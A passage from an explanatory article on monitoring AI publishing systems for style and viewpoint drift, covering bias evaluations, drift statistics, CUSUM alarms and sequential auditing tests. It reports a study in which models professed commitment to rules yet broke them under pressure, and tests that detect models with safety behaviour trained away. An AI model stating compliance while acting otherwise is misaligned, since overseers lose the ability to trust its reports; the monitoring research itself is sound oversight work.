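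OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions increased bias more than strongly conservative ones. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, though again a model from the same family graded the responses. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed political bias. Few users ask about politics, so this figure doesn't indicate how often a political column would be biased. The evaluation also left out web search and source selection, which are a large part of what a news service does.

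Both companies treat neutrality as the goal, so a publisher with a different brief has to change the scoring. Suppose the editors of a tenants' column ask the system each month for the best cases for and against rent control, and rate how persuasive each is out of 5. At launch the ratings are 4.5 and 2, a gap of 2.5. If the gap later shrinks to 1, the system has become more even-handed and has drifted from its brief.

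A model's published score also does not cover the publisher's instructions. Changing those instructions can alter the political slant of a system's output overnight, as it did before Grok's posts of July 2025.

### When the news changes

If a site's articles become more critical of landlords, the system may have changed, or landlords may have behaved worse. Comparing the site with stable outlets that cover the same events helps to separate the two:

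viewpoint change = (site now − site before) − (outlets now − outlets before)

Suppose higher scores mean more criticism of landlords. After a fire in a badly maintained block, the site's average rises from 0.10 to 0.50, and the outlets' average rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The news accounts for 0.25 of the site's 0.40 rise and leaves 0.15 unexplained.

The outlets have to be stable, but they don't have to be neutral or share the site's brief, because only the changes in their scores matter. It's best to use several with different politics and to remove any that gets a new owner or editor. If the outlets use the same AI model as the site, they could all drift together, and the subtraction would hide the drift. Fictional assignments in the probe set provide a separate check because their facts never change.

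The publisher also needs to compare its choice of subjects with everything the other outlets published, because matching articles by event can't show whether the site chose the right events. A site that writes only about evictions might cover each one just as other outlets do. If crime rises from 10% to 30% of the site's coverage but only from 12% to 15% of the other outlets' coverage, the news explains little of the site's increase. The same comparison would have helped with the Claude radio station's turn to activism, since other broadcasters covered the same shooting.

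Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, which compares Reddit comments from before and after ChatGPT's release. They measured political slant by looking for words and phrases that each side used in congressional speeches. Liberal commenters became more liberal and conservative commenters more conservative, but the 2022 US midterm elections could have caused the same shift.

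One reason to doubt that explanation is that the change was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed more signs of AI assistance. More active users experienced the same election but shifted much less. The comparison isn't conclusive, because occasional commenters may react to elections differently.

Political vocabulary also changes, so Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues built their phrase list from 2021 speeches instead of using a list from 2005. A publisher that updates its own list should rescore its old articles with the new list, or the update will look like a change of viewpoint.

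### The dispute over questionnaires

Asking a system about its politics would take much less work than analysing its articles. Researchers often use the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers place the respondent on an economic axis and a social one.

Bernardelle and colleagues defend the test as a standard measure that makes very large comparisons practical. They asked seven models to adopt 200,000 invented personas and collected more than 260 million answers. When they added an explicit ideology to the personas, the largest models' answers moved in the intended direction. They accept that fixed answers miss much of what a model might express in open-ended writing.

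Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that rewording the prompt or training a model further could change its score considerably. Training on politically neutral text had similar effects to training on political text. People don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so Kamal and colleagues doubt that the test measures a model's political bias. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also argues against judging models by questionnaires designed for people.

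Gurgurov and colleagues gave the test to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 prompt wordings in each, and found that every model's position differed significantly between languages. They also describe an earlier comparison by Röttger and colleagues, in which open-ended answers were more right-leaning and libertarian than multiple-choice ones. In the multiple-choice format, the models often stayed neutral or refused to answer.

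The critics have the better case for publishing systems. Bernardelle and colleagues show that instructions can change a model's answers to a questionnaire, but they don't show that its articles would change in the same way. A questionnaire could still be a quick check after a change of model if the wording and language stay the same. A different score would be a reason to examine the articles, but they could have drifted even if the score stayed the same.

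### Bias in the measuring tools

Any tool that measures viewpoint depends on someone's judgement about where the sides are. A classifier learns from its labellers' decisions, and a language model may have political leanings from its training. Wordscores uses no definitions of words, but Laver and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the reference texts and decide their positions. A critic could therefore say that the publisher is only measuring how far its articles are from the classifier's political bias.

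A judge's bias cancels out when the publisher measures change, as long as the bias stays constant. If a judge rates every article 0.3 too low, January's true average of +0.2 appears as −0.1 and June's +0.5 appears as +0.2, but the rise is 0.3 either way. But if the judge is biased only on immigration, publishing more immigration stories will look like a change in viewpoint, so the publisher should compare articles on the same subject.

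Using several judges also helps, though less than their agreement might suggest. Chalkidis's three models agreed closely (0.91 for responses to templates and 0.82 for responses to imitations, where 1 is perfect agreement), but models learn from much of the same text and could share a bias. Disagreements between judges may be more useful, because they identify articles that reviewers of differing politics should read.

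A publisher doesn't need a neutral judge. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias, but a publisher with a written brief only needs to measure how well articles follow it. Its editors can rank 50 articles on that basis and choose a judge that gives roughly the same order, whatever the judge's politics. If the editors can't agree on a ranking, the brief is too vague, and they should rewrite it before monitoring begins.

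## Turning comparisons into a drift score

Style embeddings and viewpoint measures describe one article at a time, but drift only shows across many articles. To measure it, the monitor has to compare a batch, such as a day's or a month's output, with the reference corpus and express the difference as a number. The formulas for doing this are sensitive to different kinds of change, so one can give a batch a high drift score while another gives it a low one.

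### Comparing the averages

The simplest drift score is the centroid distance. A centroid is the average of a group of embeddings. If x̄ is the centroid of the new batch and r̄ is the centroid of the reference corpus, then

centroid distance = |x̄ − r̄|

Chance keeps this distance above zero even when the system hasn't changed, because no two batches have exactly the same average. Let V be the average squared distance between an article and its own group's centroid. For n new articles and m reference articles, an unchanged system has

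average of (centroid distance)² = V × (1/n + 1/m)

Suppose V is 0.5 and the invented news site uses 300 of its 400 approved texts as the reference, holding out the rest. By chance alone, a day's 20 articles will typically be about 0.16 from the reference centroid, and a batch of 400 will be about 0.05 from it. A real shift of 0.10 raises the typical distance to only 0.19 for the day's articles but doubles it to 0.11 for the batch of 400. Larger batches make small shifts much easier to see, though they take longer to collect.

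More articles can't fix the other weakness of centroid distance, which is that two very different batches can have the same average.

### When every article is average

Suppose five reference articles score −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for formality. The system then starts following a template, and its next five articles all score 0. Both groups average 0, so the centroid distance is 0, even though a regular reader would notice the change.

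Energy distance catches it by comparing pairs of articles:

energy distance = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are random reference articles, Y and Y′ are random new ones, and E means the average. Here the average gap between a reference article and a new one is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2. The average gap between two reference articles is 1.6, including each article's zero gap from itself, and the average gap between two new articles is 0. The energy distance is 2 × 1.2 − 1.6 − 0 = 0.8.

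Some software reports the square root, which is 0.89 here, so the publisher should record which form it uses. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) gives the form without the root and notes that it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. That holds for complete distributions, but in small batches, counting each article's gap from itself makes even an unchanged system score above zero on average. Leaving those gaps out removes the bias and lowers the score in this example to 0.4.

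Energy distance has no fixed minimum batch size, but it becomes less informative when embeddings are long and batches are small. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) analyses this problem. Distances between long embeddings tend to cluster around a typical value, which depends mainly on the two centroids and the total spread of each group. If formality becomes less varied and sentence length becomes more varied by the same amount, the energy distance between whole embeddings may hardly change. Calculating energy distance separately for a few important features avoids this problem.

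Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses similarities instead of distances. Its squared form is

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

where k, called the kernel, is a formula for the similarity of two texts. The unbiased estimate in *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) again leaves out each text's comparison with itself. MMD and energy distance are closely related, and *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that they correspond exactly when the kernel matches the distance. A publisher that runs both shouldn't treat their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence.

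The main weakness of MMD is its sensitivity to the choice of kernel. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2h²), where h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For the five formality scores, counting all pairs, MMD² is 0.43 when h is 1 but 0.0003 when h is 10. When h is that large, every article counts as similar to every other, so the collapse into a template has almost no effect on the score. Many users set h to the median distance between texts. The publisher should use the same value of h every month.

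### Training a classifier to tell old from new

The classifier two-sample test asks whether a program can learn to tell new articles from reference articles. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of new and reference articles and label each one by its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
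4. Calculate its accuracy on the articles set aside.

accuracy = number classified correctly / number tested

If the system hasn't changed, the accuracy should be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 / (2√n) for n test articles. With 100 test articles, that is 5 percentage points.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for how often the test will detect a real difference. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 60% and the publisher accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting the difference four times out of five takes about 150 test articles, half of them new. If the true accuracy is 55%, it takes about 620. The classifier also needs separate articles for training, so a site that publishes 20 articles a day can't run a useful test every day.

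*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) criticises using the method on small collections because it calculates the result from only part of the sample. Accuracy also counts each classification only as right or wrong, which ignores how confident the classifier was.

In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, a small neural network detected the difference between five pairs of conference-paper categories every time, using 138 to 394 test examples. The standard form of MMD did so 88% to 100% of the time. But those categories, such as deep learning and neuroscience, differ in subject. A classifier could just as easily recognise this month's articles because they mention a new transport authority, even if their style and viewpoint haven't changed. To prevent this, the publisher should match the articles by subject and replace names, dates and places with placeholders. Accuracy also can't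 exceed 100%, so once the classifier is nearly perfect, the score can't show further drift.

Evidently AI, which makes monitoring software, recommends a classifier as the default after comparing several methods on comments, news and food reviews. It simulated drift by increasing the share of one category. Centroid distance and MMD responded weakly to drift in the food reviews, where the categories overlapped most. The company describes the experiment as non-academic, and most of the simulated changes were in subject or sentiment, so the experiment is weak evidence about which method best detects style drift.

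### Why MAUVE suits large publishers better

*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a method for measuring how close machine-written text is to human writing. It sorts both batches into clusters of similar embeddings and compares the share of each batch in every cluster. Call the two sets of shares p and q. The method mixes them in varying proportions λ and measures how far each set is from the mixture:

r = λp + (1 − λ)q

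KL(p‖r) = sum of p(c) × log[p(c) / r(c)] over all clusters c

MAUVE = area under the curve of exp(−s × KL(p‖r)) against exp(−s × KL(q‖r)), as λ goes from 0 to 1

The constant s sets the scale. Identical batches score 1 and very different ones score close to 0, so a drift monitor would use 1 − MAUVE.

The documentation for the *MAUVE* software recommends at least a few thousand texts in each batch, and the original experiments used 5,000. The invented site would need 250 days to publish 5,000 articles, and it has only 300 reference articles. With fewer texts, the score tends to be too high, which makes the batches look more alike than they are. The number of clusters and the value of s also affect the score, so scores are comparable only if they were calculated with the same settings and batch sizes.

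MAUVE can also miss changes in style. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, found that removing every "a", "an" and "the" from a text hardly affected scores based on clusters like MAUVE's, while reordering its sentences affected them more. A news site could stop using these words and keep nearly the same score. Clusters of style embeddings might work better, but a publisher would have to test them first.

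For a site that publishes 20 articles a day, the most practical choice is energy distance, computed on a few named features and a style embedding. Running a classifier every few weeks is also useful, mainly because it can help editors see what changed.

### Measuring spread and repetition

A high energy distance doesn't show whether the articles have moved, become more alike, or both. The publisher needs a separate measure of spread, such as the average distance between two articles in the same batch. In the formality example, this average falls from 1.6 to 0.

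| Measure | If the new scores were also −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | New scores all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 0 | 0 |
| Energy distance | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average distance from a new article to a reference article | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Spread of the new articles | 1.6 | 0 |

A monitor that averages each article's distance from the reference texts would wrongly record the third row as an improvement, because an article in the middle is fairly close to all of them. An unexplained fall in a drift score therefore deserves attention too.

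Spread can also fall because the news has narrowed. Articles from a month of flood coverage will resemble each other, so the publisher should compare their spread with that of the same number of approved flood articles.

Templates are easier to catch by counting repeated wording. A simple measure is

distinct share = number of different four-word sequences / total number of four-word sequences

Suppose 20 articles of 500 words contain no repeated sequences at first. If all 20 then include the same 100-word passage, the share of distinct sequences falls from 100% to 81%. Real articles always repeat some phrases, so they start lower. The measure also falls as a batch gets longer, so every batch should contain the same number of words.

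Some templates keep the same sentence structure while the details change. "Residents of Elm Road face a 12% rise" and "Residents of Mill Lane face an 8% rise" have no four-word sequence in common. Replacing street names and numbers with placeholders, and treating "a" and "an" as the same word, exposes the template. Checking the first and last paragraphs separately also helps, since stock openings and sign-offs are small parts of a whole article.

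### Distance, displacement and path length

A monitor that follows a system for months can measure its movement in three ways. Let y₁ be the centroid of the first batch, y₂ that of the second, and so on up to the latest, y_T:

distance from the reference = |y_T − r̄|

net displacement = |y_T − y₁|

path length = |y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |y_T − y_(T−1)|

Suppose a column starts 3 points more formal than the approved reference texts and ends 3 points less formal. Its distance from the reference is 3 at both dates, but its net displacement, the change since launch, is 6. The publisher needs both measures, because distance alone would miss this change, and displacement alone would miss a column that was wrong from its first day and never changed.

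Path length is a poor measure of drift because random movements add to it instead of canceling out. The invented site's daily score has a standard deviation of 0.010 when the system is unchanged. If the days are independent, two consecutive scores differ by an average of 0.0113. Over 250 days, chance alone produces a path length of about 2.8, while the average gap between the first and last scores is still 0.0113.

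The slow drift of 0.0002 a day that a rolling reference misses would still leave the path length at about 2.8, because the random changes are much larger.

### Do AI writers drift more than people?

This weakness affects how to interpret the temporal flattening study, because Cao and colleagues used path length as their main measure. They collected 6,086 documents written between 2012 and 2024 by 412 people: 100 scientists, 195 Reddit users and 117 HuffPost journalists. Three older commercial models, DeepSeek V1, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a counterpart to each document. Each prompt included keywords, a one-sentence summary and a target length taken from the human text.

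The models wrote each document without any history in one version of the experiment, and with summaries of what they had written for earlier years in the other. Cao and colleagues averaged each writer's documents by year and measured movement in vocabulary, meaning, and 20 features such as sentiment, sentence length and estimated personality traits.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the human moved further than the model. Each range covers the three models.

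| What moved | Path length, no history | Path length, with history | Net displacement, no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 75–85% | 77–86% | 70–75% |
| Vocabulary | 20–33% | 10–31% | 23–31% |
| Sentiment, style and personality features | 76–97% | 78–99% | 63–95% |

Net displacement shows the same split between meaning and vocabulary as path length, so the accumulation of random steps can't fully explain it. A classifier that used only the irregularity of the 20 features told human and model histories apart with 94% accuracy, compared with 75% for always guessing "model".

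These results are evidence that AI writers don't always drift more than people. A model that gets fresh instructions for every article may well be steadier in meaning than a human columnist. But much of the measured movement probably isn't drift. Each scientist contributed one abstract a year, so every yearly step compared just two abstracts, and the journalists contributed at most five articles a year. With so few documents, a long path may mean only that a writer's texts differ a lot from one another.

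The models also had no way to drift in the version without history. The same model wrote each document separately, so nothing it wrote for 2020 could influence what it wrote for 2024. The larger shift in their vocabulary must have come from the prompts and random word choice. The safest conclusion is that, given similar topics, the models' writing varied less in meaning and more in vocabulary than people's did.

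The version with history is closer to a publishing agent, but still quite different. The models saw a summary of at most 80 words for each earlier year and were told to keep their style consistent. An agent that reads its own full articles can copy phrases that a summary would leave out, as Gemini's radio station may have done. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that giving a model the full documents might produce different results.

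To settle the question for publishing agents, researchers could give two copies of an agent the same assignments for several months and keep earlier articles in context for only one of them. They could then compare each copy's net displacement with the noise floor and with the net displacement of a human columnist on the same beat.

### Reporting style and viewpoint side by side

A publisher can put different measures on a common scale by comparing each with its values at launch:

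standardised change = (score now − launch average) / launch standard deviation

The launch batches should be the same size as the new batch, because larger batches vary less. Suppose the invented site gets these results for one day. The viewpoint score comes from a contrast axis for parking charges, and a higher score means the writing is more favourable to the charges.

| Measure | Launch average | Launch standard deviation | Today | Standardised change |
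|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style distance | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.203 | +0.3 |
| Viewpoint on parking charges | +0.05 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −3.0 |
| Spread | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.59 | −0.5 |
| Distinct share | 92% | 1 point | 91% | −1.0 |

The articles still sound right, but their treatment of parking charges has changed. Averaging the absolute values of the four changes would give 1.2, which looks unremarkable. A single drift score is convenient for simple examples, but a working monitor should score style and viewpoint separately and show the direction of any change in viewpoint.

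*Embedding drift*, a chapter of an online analysis of 12 named authors, compares an embedding score with a separate test of word-based style over many time windows. For one author, the embedding score flagged 958 windows, and the style test flagged none of them. Requiring both measures to agree would have dismissed all 958. That might have been right, since the embedding score flagged at least one window for every author and may have been too sensitive. Nobody can tell without knowing which authors had really changed, so a publisher should first try its measures on articles with known changes.

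### Finding the texts and phrases behind a high score

For centroid distance, the monitor can calculate exactly how much each article contributes. Let u be the direction from the reference centroid to the batch centroid, scaled to length 1:

contribution of article i = (xᵢ − r̄) · u

The average of these contributions is the centroid distance. Suppose the distance for 20 articles is 0.12. If two articles contribute 0.75 each and the other 18 contribute 0.05 each, editors should read those two first, because the cause may be two unusual assignments. If nearly every article contributes about 0.12, the whole batch has moved.

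A classifier can also help show what changed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the examples it classified most confidently and the features that influenced its decisions. If those features are counts of words and short phrases, an editor can read them as a list. The list should include phrases typical of the reference articles as well as phrases typical of the new ones. In the parking articles, the fault was an omission, so the most useful clue might be that "will pay for road repairs" used to be common and has disappeared.

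A phrase on the list may not have caused the change in the score. To test it, the publisher can remove it from copies of the new articles, or restore the missing explanation if the suspected cause is an omission, and recalculate the score. If the score returns to its usual level, the phrase or omission accounts for the change. If the score hardly moves, the editor can reread the articles that contributed most to it beside approved articles on the same subject.

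## Setting alarm thresholds

A publisher that has chosen its drift scores still has to decide how far they can rise before someone investigates. If the limit is too low, editors will waste time on chance variation and may stop taking alarms seriously. If it's too high, the system may publish hundreds of articles that depart from the brief before anyone notices. To choose a limit, the publisher needs to know how much the scores vary when style and viewpoint are stable, and how much they rise when either one drifts.

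### Finding the noise floor

The most direct way to measure the noise floor is to give an unchanged system the same assignments twice, in separate sessions, and compare the two batches. The difference between any two batches could be unusually small or large, so the publisher should repeat the comparison several times.

That gives the right noise floor for a probe set, but the floor for published articles is higher because the news changes every day. The invented news site can estimate this higher floor from its launch-period daily scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.010.

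A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two batches. The monitor pools the articles, splits them at random into two new batches of the original sizes, and recalculates the difference. If the system hasn't changed, the difference between the old and new articles should usually be similar to those from random splits.

Suppose three old articles score 1, 2 and 3 for formality, and three new ones score 4, 5 and 6. The averages differ by 3. There are 20 ways to split the six articles into an old batch and a new batch of three each, and two of them give a difference that large in either direction, so a random split would do so 10% of the time. The old and new scores don't overlap, but three articles in each batch are too few to rule out chance.

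Two batches of 20 can be dealt in about 138 billion ways, so the monitor tries a random sample of them:

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as far apart as the real batches) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 12 of 999 shuffles are at least as far apart as the real batches, p is 13/1000, or 1.3%.

This method assumes that each article could equally well have been in either batch, so the monitor should again keep articles on the same story together and match the batches by subject.

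### Replacing the model under a fixed persona

A noise floor is especially useful when a publisher replaces its model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the same persona of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Each model answered 96 multiple-choice scenarios from 12 regulated domains, and then received a message that challenged its choice.

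Each model ran every scenario five times under each of four conditions, making 5,760 runs. The first condition was the normal set-up, and the second reloaded that set-up in a fresh session to measure the noise floor. The third left out the persona and memories. The fourth added a note saying that the underlying system had been updated but the assistant's identity and values had not changed.

Reloading the same model changed the share of choices that followed the rules by at most 0.8 percentage points. Switching between GLM and Gemma changed it by 3.3 points, and switching between Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. The difference between GLM and DeepSeek was 0.7 points, which is within the range seen from reloading alone. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models, so the same instructions can affect one model much more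 than another. The note about the update had no clear effect on any of the three.

Before each scenario, the researchers also asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. An AI judge rated every answer 4 or 5 out of 5 for commitment to the rules, even in runs where the model later broke them. A publisher therefore can't check a replacement model by asking whether it will follow the brief.

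The evidence that the two larger changes were real is not very strong. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.5-point change runs from 0.1 to 5.3, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for testing several pairs. With a standard correction for three pairs, that change would probably not be significant, and the 3.3-point change would be borderline. The noise floor is also uncertain, because each model had only one reload condition and the results are compatible with reload differences of about 3 points. In addition, the experiment tested decisions about rules, not writing. It is a good template for testing a replacement model, but a publisher should use its own assignments and reload the old model several times first.

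### How false alarms add up

Suppose the site tracks ten independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. The chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, which works out to about three days a month.

Cutting each measure's daily false alarm rate to 0.1% brings the total down to about 1%. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means raising each limit from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations above average, which makes real drift harder to detect. If the measures rise and fall together, fewer days will have false alarms, but the publisher can't assume they do without checking.

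Default settings can be much looser. For small samples, Evidently AI sets the limit at the 95th percentile of distances found within the reference data. A publisher that checked its output against this limit every day would get a false alarm from each measure about once every 20 days.

Requiring two of the ten measures to raise an alarm on the same day would cut false alarms to 0.4% of days. But it could miss a change confined to viewpoint, like the one in the parking articles.

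### Adding up small rises with CUSUM

A threshold applied to each day's score separately ignores evidence that builds up over several days. If the score is slightly high every day for two weeks, each day may look normal even though the two-week run is unusual. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method adds up these small excesses. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories still use it to monitor production.

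For the invented site, the formula is

C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + score today − 0.200 − 0.005)

The normal average is 0.200. The allowance is 0.005, half of the 0.010 rise that the monitor is meant to catch quickly. Because the sum, C, can't fall below zero, a long run of low scores can't cancel out a later rise. The monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds 0.05.

Suppose the true average rises from 0.200 to 0.210 just before day 1:

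| Day | Score | Score − 0.205 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.212 | +0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.198 | −0.007 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.215 | +0.010 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.209 | +0.004 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.221 | +0.016 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 0.203 | −0.002 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.214 | +0.009 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.207 | +0.002 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 0.211 | +0.006 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.213 | +0.008 | 0.053 |

The alarm comes on day 10, although no score came near 0.230, the limit of three standard deviations for a single day. C was last at zero on day 2, so editors should start with articles from about then. The monitor can also estimate the new average by dividing C by the number of days since it was last zero, then adding 0.205. Here that gives 0.205 + 0.053/8 = 0.212.

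An online textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average number of days before an alarm for both methods. In the site's units, the figures are:

| True average | Limit on single days | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 (no change) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.205 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.210 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.220 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.230 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small rises much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, so people often run both, according to the chapter.

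The table covers alarms in both directions. If the site watches only for rises, false alarms are half as frequent. They come about 740 days apart with the single-day limit and about 930 days apart with CUSUM. The approximation that Maghsoodloo (2013) gives in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* confirms the CUSUM figures:

average days to an alarm = (2Δb − 1 + exp(−2Δb)) / 2Δ²

Here Δ is the rise minus the allowance, and b is the limit plus 1.166, all in standard deviations. The site's limit is 5 standard deviations, so b is 6.166. After a rise of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5 and the average delay is 10.3 days. With no rise, Δ is −0.5 and false alarms come 938 days apart on average.

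Ten independent measures with these settings would together produce a false alarm about every 94 days. Raising each limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would extend that interval to about 257 days and add only two days to the average delay in detecting a rise to 0.210.

As long as the normal average stays fixed at its launch value, a drift of 0.0002 a day would usually trigger the CUSUM alarm within seven weeks. A rolling reference misses drift this slow.

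CUSUM can also show whether a repair has worked. If the publisher restarts C at 0.025 instead of zero after a repair and the score is still 0.210, the average delay before an alarm falls from 10.4 days to 6.4. In the textbook's two-sided version, the time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.

### When the assumptions fail

These figures are for daily scores that are independent, follow a bell curve, and have a known average and standard deviation. A news site's scores are unlikely to meet any of these conditions exactly.

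The site estimated the average from 20 launch days, which gives the estimate a standard error of 0.0022. If the estimate is too low by that much, false alarms will come about every 170 days instead of every 938. If it is too high by the same amount, detecting a rise to 0.210 will take about 16 days instead of 10. Extending the launch period to 80 days would halve the standard error.

Daily scores are probably not independent either, because running stories link one day's output to the next. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a deployed model's outputs depend on one another, since earlier answers and users' reactions affect later ones. If each day's score has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous day's, false alarms might come about every three months.

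The monitor can correct for this by using yesterday's score to predict today's and running CUSUM on the prediction errors. With a correlation of 0.3, the prediction is 0.200 plus 0.3 times yesterday's deviation from 0.200. This makes the errors more independent, but a lasting rise of 0.010 in the scores appears as a rise of only 0.007 in the errors, so detection takes longer. Keeping the original scores and raising the limit may be simpler. To choose the new limit, the publisher can build many artificial histories out of whole weeks from the launch period and count how often each possible limit raises a false alarm. Using whole weeks preserves most of the correlation between days.

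Distances often include a few unusually high values instead of following a bell curve. This can make false alarms far more common than the formula predicts, especially when the limit applies to single days. Twenty launch days are too few to show how often such values occur, so the publisher should treat early limits as provisional.

Even if every assumption holds, a false alarm can come well before the 938-day average. About one site in ten would have one within the first 100 days, and half would within about 650. In a simulation by SigmaXL, which makes statistical software, the median time to a false alarm was 255 samples.

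### Looking every day

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the publisher fixes the amount of data in advance and tests it once. The chance is higher if a dashboard repeats the test every morning on all the output so far. With ten equally spaced tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With a hundred, it is about 37%, and it keeps rising as testing continues.

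CUSUM doesn't have this problem because its limit already accounts for daily checks, but it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising one, however often anyone checks the results.

One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. Suppose a classifier compares one launch article with one new article on the same subject and tries to pick the new one. If the system hasn't changed, the classifier will be right half the time. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 after each correct answer and multiplies it by 0.8 after each wrong one. Because the average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1, the wealth doesn't grow on average if the system hasn't changed.

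The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that if the bets are fair, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the classifier is right 60% of the time, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 150 pairs, or seven or eight days at the invented site. If it's right 70% of the time, about 50 pairs are enough.

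With fixed bets, the monitor loses wealth while the system is unchanged. After 1,000 pairs without a change, its wealth would typically be less than a hundred-millionth of its starting value. If the classifier then became right 60% of the time, the monitor's wealth would take about 58 days to reach 20. A publisher could restart the test every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

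*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses bets that adapt to the data, with a small neural network learning from earlier batches how to bet on the next. The researchers gave the same prompts to an original model and a possibly altered one, and scored both sets of answers for toxicity. When they had trained away the models' safety behaviour, the test detected even the least changed versions nearly 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

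This test suits a probe set because both versions of the system receive the same assignments. CUSUM is more practical for published articles because it doesn't require a matching article from the old system or a stored record of past losses.

### A detectable change and one that matters

With enough articles, a monitor can detect changes that no editor would care about. Over 250 independent days, the site's average score has a standard error of about 0.0006. A rise of 0.002 would be more than three times that, but only a fifth of the usual day-to-day variation.

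Richter and colleagues deal with this by adding a tolerance, ε. They divide the result of each bet by exp(ε), so wealth grows only if the difference is larger than the tolerance. In one test, they set ε to the difference caused by changing only the settings for random word choice. In another, they set it to the difference between two ways of prompting the same model. A publisher could set ε to the difference caused by a harmless change, such as reordering the approved examples.

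To learn which changes matter, the publisher needs editors to rate batches of articles against the brief. It can create some of these batches by removing one rule from the brief, having the system write new articles, and mixing these in known proportions with articles that follow the full brief. The editors shouldn't know which batches are altered.

Suppose the site gets the following results. The delays are for the CUSUM settings above, and the other figures are invented.

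| Altered articles in each batch | Average score | Average delay | Articles published before the alarm | Batches that editors reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.206 | 26 days | 520 | 15% |
| 25% | 0.215 | 6 days | 110 | 55% |
| 50% | 0.230 | 2.6 days | 50 | 95% |

If the publisher will tolerate a score of 0.206 but not 0.215, it can raise the allowance to 0.0105, halfway between the two rises. A lasting score of 0.206 would then trigger an alarm only about every 620 days. The average delay at 0.215 would increase from about 6 days to 11.

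Altered batches also show whether a measure responds to the problem at all. A low false alarm rate is not evidence that a monitor will catch real drift. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM and four other detectors on 100-turn conversations in which models had to keep track of budgets, stock and similar records. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns. Coherence and consistency fell far less, and repeated answers became more alike. Şenol set the detectors' limits using conversations with no scheduled change, but none of the detectors gave a reliable early warning across the models. A single conversation was also too short to reveal anything but a very large drop.

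The publisher should repeat the exercise for each important rule in the brief, because a measure that detects missing explanations may not detect a hostile tone. The publisher also needs to tune the thresholds to its own texts, as Evidently AI concluded from its experiments.

Human ratings take time, so the publisher may want to supplement them with ratings from an AI judge. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that combines a limited number of human labels with labels from a monitoring model. In a test on question answering, the error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The method kept false alarms below its 15% target and raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with step 530 for the method it was tested against. This shortened a 250-step delay by only about 30 steps, so a publisher should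 check how often its judge agrees with its editors before relying on it.

### Separate limits for review and stopping
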